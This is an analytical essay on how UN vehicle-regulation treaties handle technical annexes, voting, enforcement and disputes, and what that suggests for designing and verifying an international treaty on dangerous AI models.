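For a level 3 car on a motorway, the duty is to control the car, the deeming clause is Article 8(5bis), and the technical rule is Regulation 157. When governments amend Regulation 157, they change what counts as control under the convention without changing its wording.

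Lawyers call this technique incorporation by reference. One text gives legal effect to rules in another document instead of repeating them. A static reference names a dated version of the other document, while a dynamic reference applies to whichever version is current. A static reference to the 2020 version of Regulation 157 would have tied the convention to that version's limit of 60 km/h. Neither Article 8(5bis) nor Article 34bis names a version, so both references are presumably dynamic.

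The two articles refer to different rules. Article 8(5bis), as printed in Tractatenblad, refers only to international rules and does not require a country to apply them. Kenya belongs to the Vienna Convention but is not among the 57 parties that apply Regulation 157, according to the United Nations list. Read literally, the article means that a lane-keeping system that complies with Regulation 157 still meets the driver's duty of control in Kenya. The convention therefore has the same effect in every member country, but Kenya cannot vote on amendments to the regulation that change what its own treaty obligation means. Kenya can still enforce its speed limits and other traffic laws.

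Article 34bis, in the United Nations text, also refers to domestic rules. Kenya would therefore have to write its own rules before a driverless taxi there could count as having a driver. This leaves Kenya in full control of its rules but makes rules less uniform across countries.

References to domestic law work well in a treaty when neighbouring countries can safely have different rules on the subject. A treaty limiting dangerous AI models would be a poor place for them, because each government could then decide for itself what counts as compliance.

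### Voting rules under the two construction agreements

Governments have made the more fundamental parts of the vehicle agreements harder to change. The thresholds below come from the United Nations' current text of the 1958 Agreement and its text of the 1998 Agreement.

| What governments want to change | Vote needed | What can stop it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Add a UN Regulation (1958) | Four-fifths of parties voting | Objections from more than a fifth of all parties within six months |
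| Amend a UN Regulation (1958) | Four-fifths of those voting, among parties that apply it | Objections from more than a fifth of the parties that apply it within six months |
| Amend the schedules of common procedures (1958) | Unanimity of those voting, among parties that apply any Regulation | One objection from such a party within six months |
| Amend the 1958 Agreement itself | None | One objection within nine months |
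| Add or amend a Global Technical Regulation (1998) | Consensus of those voting | Nothing internationally, but each party decides whether to adopt it at home |

At least half of the parties entitled to vote on a UN Regulation must be present. In a vote on Regulation 177 recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, 35 of the 62 parties that apply it were present, and all 35 voted in favour. The required four-fifths majority was 28 votes, so the European Union's 27 members could have passed the amendment with the support of one other country.

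According to the European Parliament, the threshold was two-thirds until the last revision of the 1958 Agreement. Under that rule, the EU's members could have passed the same amendment on their own. The higher threshold gives other countries more influence, but not at every meeting. If only the minimum of 31 parties had attended, 25 votes would have been enough, and the EU could still have passed the amendment alone.

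A government can object to a new Regulation, or it can agree but give notice that it will not apply the Regulation, as the United Nations notice on Regulation 185 explains. If it does neither, the Regulation binds it. But an amendment, once adopted, binds every party that applies the Regulation, including those that voted against it. A government can avoid the change only by giving a year's notice that it will stop applying the whole Regulation.

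Each amended text counts as a separate version of the Regulation, and several versions can apply at the same time. Suppose Japan approves a new car under an old version of Regulation 157, as the 1958 Agreement allows. Germany must accept approvals under the latest version, but it has to accept Japan's approval only if the amendment's transitional provisions require it. A manufacturer that sells only in Japan can therefore keep its old design for longer, while one that exports has a reason to update.

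The 1958 Agreement also has a procedure for new technologies that conflict with a Regulation. A country can ask the other parties that apply the Regulation for permission to approve a product that uses the technology, and granting permission takes a four-fifths vote.

Under the 1998 Agreement, a government that voted for a Global Technical Regulation must start its domestic adoption process but can still decline to adopt the regulation. If it declines, it must explain why to the UN Secretary-General within 60 days. It may also admit compliant products without adopting the regulation, or adopt it and later repeal it after giving notice and reasons. The agreement's preamble recognises each country's right to set stricter rules, as China plans to do.

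Rules are harder to pass under the 1998 Agreement than under the 1958 Agreement, but countries can avoid them more easily. This helps to explain why the United States and China could accept the 1998 Agreement.

### From 60 to 130 km/h under Regulation 157

In September 2020, four months before Regulation 157 took effect, Germany proposed raising its maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h and allowing automated lane changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* records that ten other governments and the European Commission were "rather supportive".

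The experts still had to work out how a car should change lanes at more than 60 km/h, when it may cross a lane marking to avoid a collision, and what its recorder must store. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a special group co-chaired by the United Kingdom prepared the text. An American expert co-chaired the group that reviewed the data recording provisions, although the United States is not a party to the 1958 Agreement. Carmakers and parts suppliers also commented. GRVA finished the draft in May 2022 and WP.29 adopted it in June.

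The amendment took effect on 4 January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The change had taken about 27 months, mostly spent on drafting. Future Transport-News reported that the amendment applied to cars and light vehicles and kept the original restrictions on the type of road. The driver still had to be available to take over.

Neither convention changed to allow the higher speed. Article 34bis took effect in July 2022, a month after WP.29 adopted the higher speed, but the change in speed did not depend on the article because a level 3 car still has a driver.

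Governments amended Regulation 157 in November 2021 to cover lorries, buses and coaches. According to Macau Business, the amendment kept the 60 km/h limit and added requirements for heavy vehicles, such as sensors that cover the full length of a lorry and its trailer.

Vehicle Regulations change too often, and in too much detail, for a diplomatic conference to handle. GlobalAutoRegs' *1958 Agreement* (2022) lists 62 amendments adopted at the November 2021 session, all expected to take effect on the same day in June 2022. In March 2026 governments amended 21 Regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that in June they adopted 92 amendments adapting older rules to automated driving, along with Regulation 185 and new requirements for driver assistance.

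### The optional annexes of the Geneva Convention

Putting a rule in an annex does not by itself make it flexible. The Geneva Convention has annexes too, and countries can exclude two of them when they join. Under Annex 1, a bicycle with an auxiliary engine of up to 50 cubic centimetres is not a motor vehicle. Annex 2 contains rules on priority at junctions.

According to declarations in the United Nations records, 35 of the 103 parties have excluded at least one of these annexes. Eighteen excluded both, 16 excluded only Annex 1, and the Netherlands excluded only Annex 2. Countries have continued to do this for 70 years. Croatia and Liechtenstein excluded Annex 1 when they joined in 2020, and Estonia did so in 2021.

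This option probably made the convention easier to join, since a country did not have to change its moped law or its priority rules. But a driver crossing a border could not count on either rule applying abroad. For countries that accepted the annexes, the text is as hard to amend as the rest of the convention, because changing an annex also requires written acceptance from two-thirds of the parties.

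Countries can also decline UN Regulations, but those that apply a Regulation receive its updates automatically, and an exporter's government has a commercial reason to apply it. Governments would not have that commercial reason to apply an AI annex that restrains companies, so the countries whose participation mattered most would probably be the most inclined to decline it.

### A sample duty and annex for AI

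The following draft is an illustration, not a published proposal. The numbers are only examples.

> **Treaty duty.** Each party shall ensure that nobody in its territory uses or releases an AI model that poses an unacceptable risk of mass casualties. **Deeming clause.** A party meets this duty for a model covered by the annex if its national authority has confirmed that the model satisfies the latest version of the annex. **Annex entry.** This entry covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Before anyone uses such a model outside a sealed test environment, the national authority must measure how much it helps people without biology training plan the production of a dangerous pathogen. If the model raises their success rate by more than five percentage points over internet search alone, nobody may use it outside that environment.

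Suppose 4 per cent of volunteers succeed with internet search and 7 per cent with the model. The difference is three percentage points, so the model satisfies the entry. If 12 per cent succeed with the model, the difference is eight points, and the developer must keep the model sealed until it has added safeguards and the authority has repeated the test.

The computing threshold determines only which models the authority must test. If a developer built a dangerous model with less computation, the deeming clause would not cover it, but the treaty duty would apply, and the government would have to act on whatever evidence it had. This is an advantage over a treaty that consists only of a threshold.

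Unlike Article 34bis, the deeming clause refers to the international annex but not to domestic rules. A country could set a stricter standard at home, but a weaker one would not satisfy the treaty.

A committee of all the parties, with one vote each, could change the annex entry under these rules:

| Decision | Vote | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten the entry, for example by adding a test | Four-fifths of those voting | After three months, unless more than a fifth of all parties object |
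| Loosen the entry, for example by removing a test | Consensus of those voting | After six months, unless any party objects |
| Keep the computing threshold for another year | Four-fifths of those voting | Immediately |
| No decision on the threshold | None | The threshold halves at the end of the year |

Tightening a rule would require the same majority as under the 1958 Agreement, and loosening one would require consensus, as under the 1998 Agreement. A party could not opt out of an amendment and remain in the treaty.

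The United States and China might refuse to join on these terms, because other countries could tighten the rules against their wishes. The 1998 Agreement contains a possible compromise. Governments can add a national rule to a list of candidates for global regulation with a third of the votes, but that third must include the European Community, Japan or the United States. An AI treaty could require that any majority for tightening include at least one of the two leading AI powers. If each insisted on its own veto, the annex would change only when both agreed, and the automatic reduction in the threshold would matter more.

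### Do annexes give experts too much power?

The change to Regulation 157 raised the maximum speed for automated driving from 60 to 130 km/h. A crash at the higher speed involves about 4.7 times as much energy, because energy rises with the square of speed, so voters could reasonably see the change as a political decision about how much danger is acceptable. But a technical working party wrote it with carmakers present, and governments adopted it by the same procedure they use to correct a tyre rule.

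The EU's preparations for a session in June 2026 show how little time elected politicians may have. The session began on 23 June, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) is dated 1 June. The proposal covered changes to more than 90 existing Regulations and three new ones. One item would stop authorities from certifying bicycle tyres as moped tyres, and another concerned driver-assistance systems that begin motorway manoeuvres without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel. The European Parliament has no vote on the EU's position.

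These Regulations also replace ordinary legislation. The European Commission notes that the EU repealed more than 50 of its own directives and adopted UN Regulations in their place. The Regulations therefore took over some of the detailed work legislators had done, as well as covering subjects they had never regulated.

Defenders of the system can reply that experts only draft Regulations, while governments vote on them and then have six months to object. Parliaments also approved the treaty, which limits Regulations mainly to technical requirements, test methods and conditions for approval. Under the 1998 Agreement, a working party must publish the reasons for its recommendation, including why it rejected the alternatives.

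This reply shows that the procedure is lawful and open. It is less convincing about whether parliament has real control, because few members could, or would want to, study 90 Regulations in three weeks. An AI annex with a handful of entries would be easier to supervise. The treaty could require each government to send a proposed change to its parliament at the start of the objection period, with a short explanation of who it would affect.

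The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, already has a procedure of this kind. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it lets the European Commission change that threshold. The European Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months, and can extend that period, so elected politicians can reject a new threshold without having to calculate it themselves.

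An annex should also not be able to create new kinds of obligation. The sample treaty's duty is to prevent mass casualties, so a committee could add a test for biological risk but not a rule on copyright or political speech, no matter how many experts favoured one.

### Could governments weaken the annex quietly?

Under the 1958 Agreement, loosening a UN Regulation takes the same majority as tightening it. This is reasonable for vehicles, because better technology often justifies a looser limit. The higher speed limit in Regulation 157 came with added requirements on lane changes and data recording, so the change did not simply weaken the regulation.

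With AI, governments would be more tempted to weaken the rules. A country whose companies were about to fail a test could press for an easier one, and the change might look like a technical correction. Work under the 1998 Agreement must not lower the level of protection within any party's jurisdiction, but the parties don't vote separately on whether a proposal would do so. Requiring a different majority to loosen a rule, as the sample annex does, gives that principle more force. Governments would probably argue about which changes count as loosening, so the treaty should apply the stricter procedure when there is doubt.

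A fixed threshold can also weaken without any vote by the committee. Suppose that better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 8 × 10^26 operations today would need 4 × 10^26 next year, 2 × 10^26 the year after, and 10^26 in the third year. By then it would no longer exceed the threshold, although it would be just as dangerous.

One answer is automatic review. National rules on the 1998 Agreement's list of candidates lapse after five years unless governments vote to keep them. An AI limit should not lapse in the same way, because that would reward any country that prevented a decision. In the sample annex, the threshold instead halves each year unless governments vote in public to keep it where it is.

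The reduction could go too far. After ten years without a vote, the threshold would be about a thousandth of the original, and authorities might have to test models that pose no serious danger. Developers and their governments would then have good reason to ask for a vote, whereas the people a limit is meant to protect may not notice when it slowly becomes too lax.

### What if governments disagree about the duty itself?

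Technical annexes let engineers continue working during the dispute over whether the traffic conventions allowed driverless vehicles, but did not settle it. The work could continue because level 3 cars still had drivers and each country controlled its own roads.

An AI treaty might fail at the same point. If the United States and China disagreed about whether to limit their most capable models at all, the choice of test would be a minor problem. They could both sign a vague duty and leave the threshold to an annex, but the threshold might be what they disagreed about, and one set far above any planned training run would restrain nobody. Governments could announce the treaty first and negotiate the actual limit later, in a committee that gets less public attention.

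Negotiators can reduce this risk by agreeing on the first version of the annex before anyone signs. They can also put a maximum in the treaty itself. For example, the annex might start with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the treaty might prohibit the committee from raising it above 10^27. A government that could not accept the maximum would have to refuse the treaty openly.

The same reasoning applies to other rules. Governments should put a provision in the treaty if changing it would alter the bargain they made. Such provisions include what harm they are trying to prevent, whether military models are covered, who may authorise a model, and how the committee votes. The annex can contain what they expect to measure better with experience, such as the number of volunteers in a test or the computing threshold below the agreed maximum.

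Separating the treaty from its technical annexes is most useful when governments share an aim but do not yet know how to measure progress towards it. Two rivals might agree that no model should help amateurs make a biological weapon, yet disagree about whether tests with volunteers, automated questions or laboratory trials give the best evidence. They could put the duty in the treaty and a provisional test in an annex, then improve the test every few months. An annex cannot settle a disagreement about the aim itself, as when one government wants to keep such a model for its own armed forces.

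## Who checks compliance, and what happens when a rule is broken?

National authorities enforce the vehicle agreements, which mainly set out how those authorities should deal with each other. No international body inspects cars or factories under the agreements. WP.29 writes the rules and UNECE's secretariat passes notices between governments, but neither can fine a manufacturer, order a recall or punish a country that approves vehicles carelessly.

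### Who acts against whom

Under the 1958 Agreement, a manufacturer may apply to only one country for approval of a given vehicle type, but it can choose which. The steps below come from the United Nations text of the agreement, except for the in-service reports, which Regulation 185 adds, and recalls, which national law provides for.

| Step | Who acts | Towards whom | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
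| Approval | Approval authority | Manufacturer | Grants or refuses approval |
| Tests | Technical service | Manufacturer | Runs or supervises the tests |
| Checks on testers | Approval authority or accreditation body | Technical service | Assesses its skills; can suspend it |
| Checks on production | Authority that gave the approval | Manufacturer | Inspects factories and tests samples |
| Reports from service | Manufacturer | Authority that gave the approval | Reports serious events and trends |
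| Complaint from abroad | Another country's authority | Authority that gave the approval | Reports a fault, which that authority must get corrected |
| National ban | Any other party | Manufacturer | Prohibits sale and use on its territory |
| Withdrawal | Authority that gave the approval | Manufacturer | Suspends or ends the approval |
| Recall | National regulator | Manufacturer | Makes it repair vehicles already sold |

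The technical services that run the tests must be free of any influence that could bias their results, and their skills must be reviewed at least every three years. However, manufacturers normally pay for the tests, and a Regulation can let a manufacturer act as its own technical service.

The authority must also review each factory's controls at least once every three years, and its inspectors may pick samples at random. A large factory can build more than half a million cars between reviews, so the system depends mostly on the manufacturer's own checks.

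Suppose the Dutch authority has approved a driverless taxi, and the Belgian authority finds that it often fails to notice cyclists at dusk. Belgium tells the Dutch authority, which must get the fault corrected and immediately inform every other party. If the company hasn't corrected it within three months, the Dutch authority must suspend or withdraw the approval. It can extend this deadline by up to three months, unless another country that applies the Regulation objects.

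Meanwhile, Belgium can ban the taxi on its own territory, but it cannot cancel the Dutch approval. The agreement sets no penalty for the Netherlands if its authority was careless or misses the deadline.

Governments can also break the rules by refusing products they are required to accept. In 2021 the tyre makers' organisation ETRTO complained that several countries were demanding extra documents for tyres that other countries had already approved. WP.29 had little power to make them stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it responded by pointing to the duty of mutual recognition in the 1958 Agreement.

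### Disputes between governments

Under both the Geneva and Vienna traffic conventions, a government can take a dispute about the treaty to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for cases between states. Some parties have opted out of this clause. The figures below come from a count of United Nations records for both conventions.

| | Geneva Convention | Vienna Convention |
|---|---|---|
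| Clause | Article 33 | Article 52 |
| Parties in 2026 | 103 | 91 |
| Parties that exclude the clause | At least 4 | 20 |

Albania, Romania, Russia and Venezuela have excluded the clause in the Geneva Convention. Czechoslovakia also ratified with a reservation, but the record does not give its subject. The 20 parties that have excluded the Vienna clause include Russia, Ukraine, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Türkiye and Viet Nam. Sweden is also among them, but its reservation is worded as a refusal to send its disputes to arbitration. Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Bulgaria and Poland withdrew their exclusions between 1989 and 1997, during and after the end of communist rule.

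The difference between the conventions probably has a legal explanation. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention expressly lets a country exclude the clause. Under the Geneva Convention, the United Kingdom refused to accept such exclusions because it thought parties had no right to make them.

A dispute between two countries cannot go to court if either has excluded the clause that allows it. Of the 91 parties to the Vienna Convention, 71 accept the clause, so about 61 per cent of the possible pairs of parties (2,485 of 4,095) could take a dispute to court.

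No government appears ever to have taken a dispute to court under either convention. A judgment could have settled the dispute over whether Article 8 allowed vehicles without a human driver. But a government that already allowed driverless taxis risked a ruling that they were illegal, and one that read the article strictly had little to gain from suing. It was safer for both to negotiate in WP.1.

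The 1958 Agreement provides for binding arbitration, but a country can exclude it when it joins. Disputes about the meaning of a UN Regulation follow a separate procedure. An authority that has to make a significant interpretation before approving a vehicle must consult the other authorities, which have 14 days to reply. If they still disagree, the question goes to a working party, which looks for an agreed answer or proposes an amendment, and nobody outside the negotiations gives a final ruling.

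### The diesel scandal

Volkswagen fitted roughly 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests. European authorities had approved most of these cars, and about 8.5 million of them were in Europe, but the software was discovered in the United States, which is not a party to the 1958 Agreement.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars, taken with onboard equipment on American roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the study. Californian and federal regulators followed up, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

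EU law already prohibited such software, so the main problem was enforcement. Authorities relied on a laboratory test that the software could detect, and they may also have been reluctant to suspect a large employer. Germany ordered the recall of 2.4 million cars that October, but in December 2016 the European Commission opened proceedings against Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and the United Kingdom for failing to penalise Volkswagen.

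A related dispute over Fiat showed the weakness of relying on the authority that approved a car. German officials found that the emission controls on some Fiat models weakened after about 22 minutes, when the standard test took about 20. Italy had approved the cars and maintained that they were legal. Germany couldn't withdraw an Italian approval, so it complained to the Commission, which tried to mediate and then opened proceedings against Italy in May 2017.

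The EU reformed its system with a law that has applied since September 2020. The main changes were:

- Each country must check cars already on the market, at a rate of at least one for every 40,000 new registrations in the previous year. For Germany, with about 2.8 million registrations, that means about 70 checks.
- A country can act against a dangerous or non-compliant vehicle without leaving the matter to the authority that approved it.
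- The Commission can test vehicles itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to 30,000 euros per vehicle.
- The Commission also assesses how national authorities carry out approvals and market checks.

The EU also introduced emissions tests on real roads, which are harder for software to recognise. The reform added a central enforcer above the national authorities. The EU could do this because its member countries had already given the Commission and the EU's courts power over them. The other parties to the 1958 Agreement have not given anyone such power.

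### California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving

The Waymo case shows that a local authority can act precisely when it controls permission to drive. On 11 November 2026, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, according to Fortune. Several had entered an area closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

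California restricted only the kind of driving that had gone wrong and let the taxis keep running on city streets. It did not need a decision from another country or an international body. The order applied only within the state, but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the United States, for the second time that year. By the end of the month the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

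In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis may be correct and the ban justified, because a fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still handle closed roads badly. A regulator can restrict that behaviour without deciding whether the fleet is safe overall.

### Tesla's driver assistance system in Europe

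By April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, had approved Tesla's supervised driving software, formerly called Full Self-Driving and now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The software is a level 2 system, so a human must watch the road. EU law lets one country approve technology that existing rules do not cover, at first only for its own roads. Other countries may accept that approval, and a committee of all member states can extend it to the whole EU. The 1958 Agreement has a similar procedure for exemptions.

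The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objected that a closed committee could allow hands-off driving across Europe based on a single national approval (*Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, 2026). By October, seven other countries, including Belgium, Denmark and the Czech Republic, had granted national approvals, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026). The same article cites a Reuters investigation that found the evidence for the system's safety weaker than Tesla claimed.

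EU-wide approval needs the votes of 55 per cent of member states (15 of 27), representing 65 per cent of the population. Germany's transport minister supported a fast decision (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). Italy's endorsement in November brought the number of states in favour to 12, according to Prior (2026, *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*).

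The committee spent only 25 minutes on the matter at its October meeting and did not vote. Concerns about speed were one of the obstacles, according to *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026), which also reported the length and outcome of the discussion. The next opportunity for a vote may be 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

Meanwhile, in November, RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the margin by which the approved software could exceed speed limits from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, as Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. Where the limit is 50 km/h, this lowered the maximum speed from 75 to 55 km/h. Tesla still needed other governments' votes, which probably encouraged the change.

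The dispute shows that authorities can examine the same system and reach different decisions, even within the EU. It also shows the benefit of asking more than one government, because a margin that had satisfied the Dutch authority did not hold up when others examined it. But outsiders have trouble judging who is right. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla asked for its safety file to stay confidential. The filmed drivers also led a US congressman to ask the American regulator whether Tesla's driver monitoring works.

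### Where national enforcement is weak

National authorities differ in skill. The 1958 Agreement allows a country to issue approvals only if it has the technical competence to do so, but nobody outside the country has to confirm that it does. Australia, a party to the agreement, issues no type approvals. Assessing a safety case for an automated vehicle takes more judgement than assessing a brake test, so differences in skill will probably matter more under Regulation 185.

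Manufacturers can take advantage of this by choosing a lenient authority. Authorities often charge for their work, which gives them a reason to keep customers. A popular authority is not necessarily lenient, however, because companies may also choose it for being competent and quick. As a safeguard, authorities can ask each other for lists of the approvals they have refused or withdrawn.

Software updates make an approval harder to rely on. Only the authority that approved a vehicle can amend the approval after an update, and it decides whether the change is minor or needs new tests. A mistake can reach every car in a fleet overnight, but so can a correction. The Dutch proposal to audit companies' management of AI instead of approving each model update would make choosing good auditors even more important.

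Governments have made more progress in sharing approvals than in sharing information about incidents. Authorities have uploaded approvals to a database, DETA, where others can check whether an approval is genuine and still valid. By 13 November 2026, it held 153,000 approvals from 23 authorities, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The agreement has far more parties than that, although some issue few approvals or none.

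Under the agreement, a country can also request the information behind another country's decision to grant, refuse or withdraw an approval. This right does not clearly cover the crash reports that a company files later. The group that manages DETA is considering adding a library of driving scenarios for automated vehicles. The library would help authorities test for the same dangers, but the Belgian authority would not learn from it that a taxi had hit a cyclist in Rotterdam.

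Enforcement is even weaker under the 1998 Agreement. If a country decides not to adopt a Global Technical Regulation, its manufacturers have no international rule to break.

### What would make AI developers comply?

Carmakers accept audits because they cannot sell a car in most large markets without meeting the local rules. An AI developer can profit from a model before selling it, for example by using it in its own research. An agreement that restrains developers would therefore need to control something they can't do without. This comparison is an inference from how the two industries work.

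Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A few governments could therefore stop a developer from getting the chips it needs to train a forbidden model, whereas a ban on selling the model would come after training. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

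This threat would work less well on a country that already has large stocks of chips, because chips keep working for years. Smugglers can get around export controls, and China is building up its own production. The threat would also be hard to use against the United States, whose companies design the chips and whose government controls many of the exports.

A cloud provider can disconnect a customer within minutes and can see roughly how much computing power the customer uses. Governments could require providers to identify large customers and report suspicious AI training. This would work best on smaller developers, because Google and some other leading developers run their own data centres and would be reporting on themselves.

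Rules on who may sell AI services are the closest equivalent to vehicle approval. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. This gives a developer that wants European customers a strong reason to comply, but a sales ban does little to stop a company or a government from using a model internally.

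None of these alone has the effect that vehicle approval has on a carmaker. Together they could put considerable pressure on a private company, provided its government wanted the rules enforced. If the government itself was breaking the agreement, other countries would first have to find out.

### Can inspectors verify how a company trains a model?

Most verification proposals focus on computing power because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to count than lines of code. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would put even fairly small groups of chips, those equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, in facilities that inspectors could monitor.

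In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit describes how inspectors might check a training run. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model weights held in its memory. The developer would keep an account of its training, including the data and the program. Inspectors would take records from a sample of chips, compare them with the account and repeat short stretches of the training to see whether they got the same result.

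Inspectors might not need many chips. If a secret training run used a share *f* of the registered chips and inspectors checked *n* of them at random, the chance of picking at least one chip from the run would be about

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent. A random check of 300 chips has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 10,000. This assumes that the country cannot falsify the records or move the run to avoid inspection.

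It also assumes that the secret run uses registered chips. If the country has a hidden data centre, inspectors could check every registered chip and find nothing. Governments would therefore have to track chips from the factory and look for undeclared sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Wasil, Reed and colleagues, considers satellite images, energy use, customs data and whistleblowers for this purpose, as well as inspections and devices built into chips.

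*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance that could back each other up. They rely on chip security features, separate monitoring devices and people such as whistleblowers. The paper concludes that countries could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the necessary tools still have to be built and tested against determined cheating. It also warns that governments could abuse the tools or use them to concentrate power.

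Reliable monitoring of chips could show that a company had stayed within a computing limit, but not whether its model could help somebody make a biological weapon. To find that out, someone has to test the model itself and see the evidence behind the company's safety claims, as an approval authority does for an automated vehicle.

### National regulators or international inspectors?

Some governments object to an international enforcer on principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. There are also practical reasons to leave enforcement to national regulators, who can enter a company's premises under their own law and may act faster, as California did with Waymo. Developers also have less reason to fear that foreign inspectors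 will steal their secrets.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever took the opposite view in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that the world would probably eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most capable AI, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers were following safety standards. Scher and colleagues also want international monitoring, so that each country can see whether its rivals are complying.

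The disagreement depends partly on whether a developer's own government wants to enforce the rule. It usually does when a taxi is dangerous, because its own residents are on the road. But in the diesel case, the pollution harmed Germans too, and German authorities still did not find the cheating. A government that regards an AI developer as a military asset would have an even stronger reason not to look closely.

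The certification system that Trager and colleagues propose is a compromise in which national regulators would supervise companies and an international organisation would check the regulators. It resembles the EU's reform after the diesel scandal. It is a reasonable model for commercial AI, although the threat of trade restrictions would put less pressure on the United States and China than on smaller countries.

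AI inspectors would also need a right of access, which the West Virginia researchers did not need. Anyone can get hold of a car and measure its exhaust emissions without asking the manufacturer. Outsiders can test an AI model in a similar way once it is on sale, but they cannot examine one that a company uses only internally unless the company or the law gives them access.
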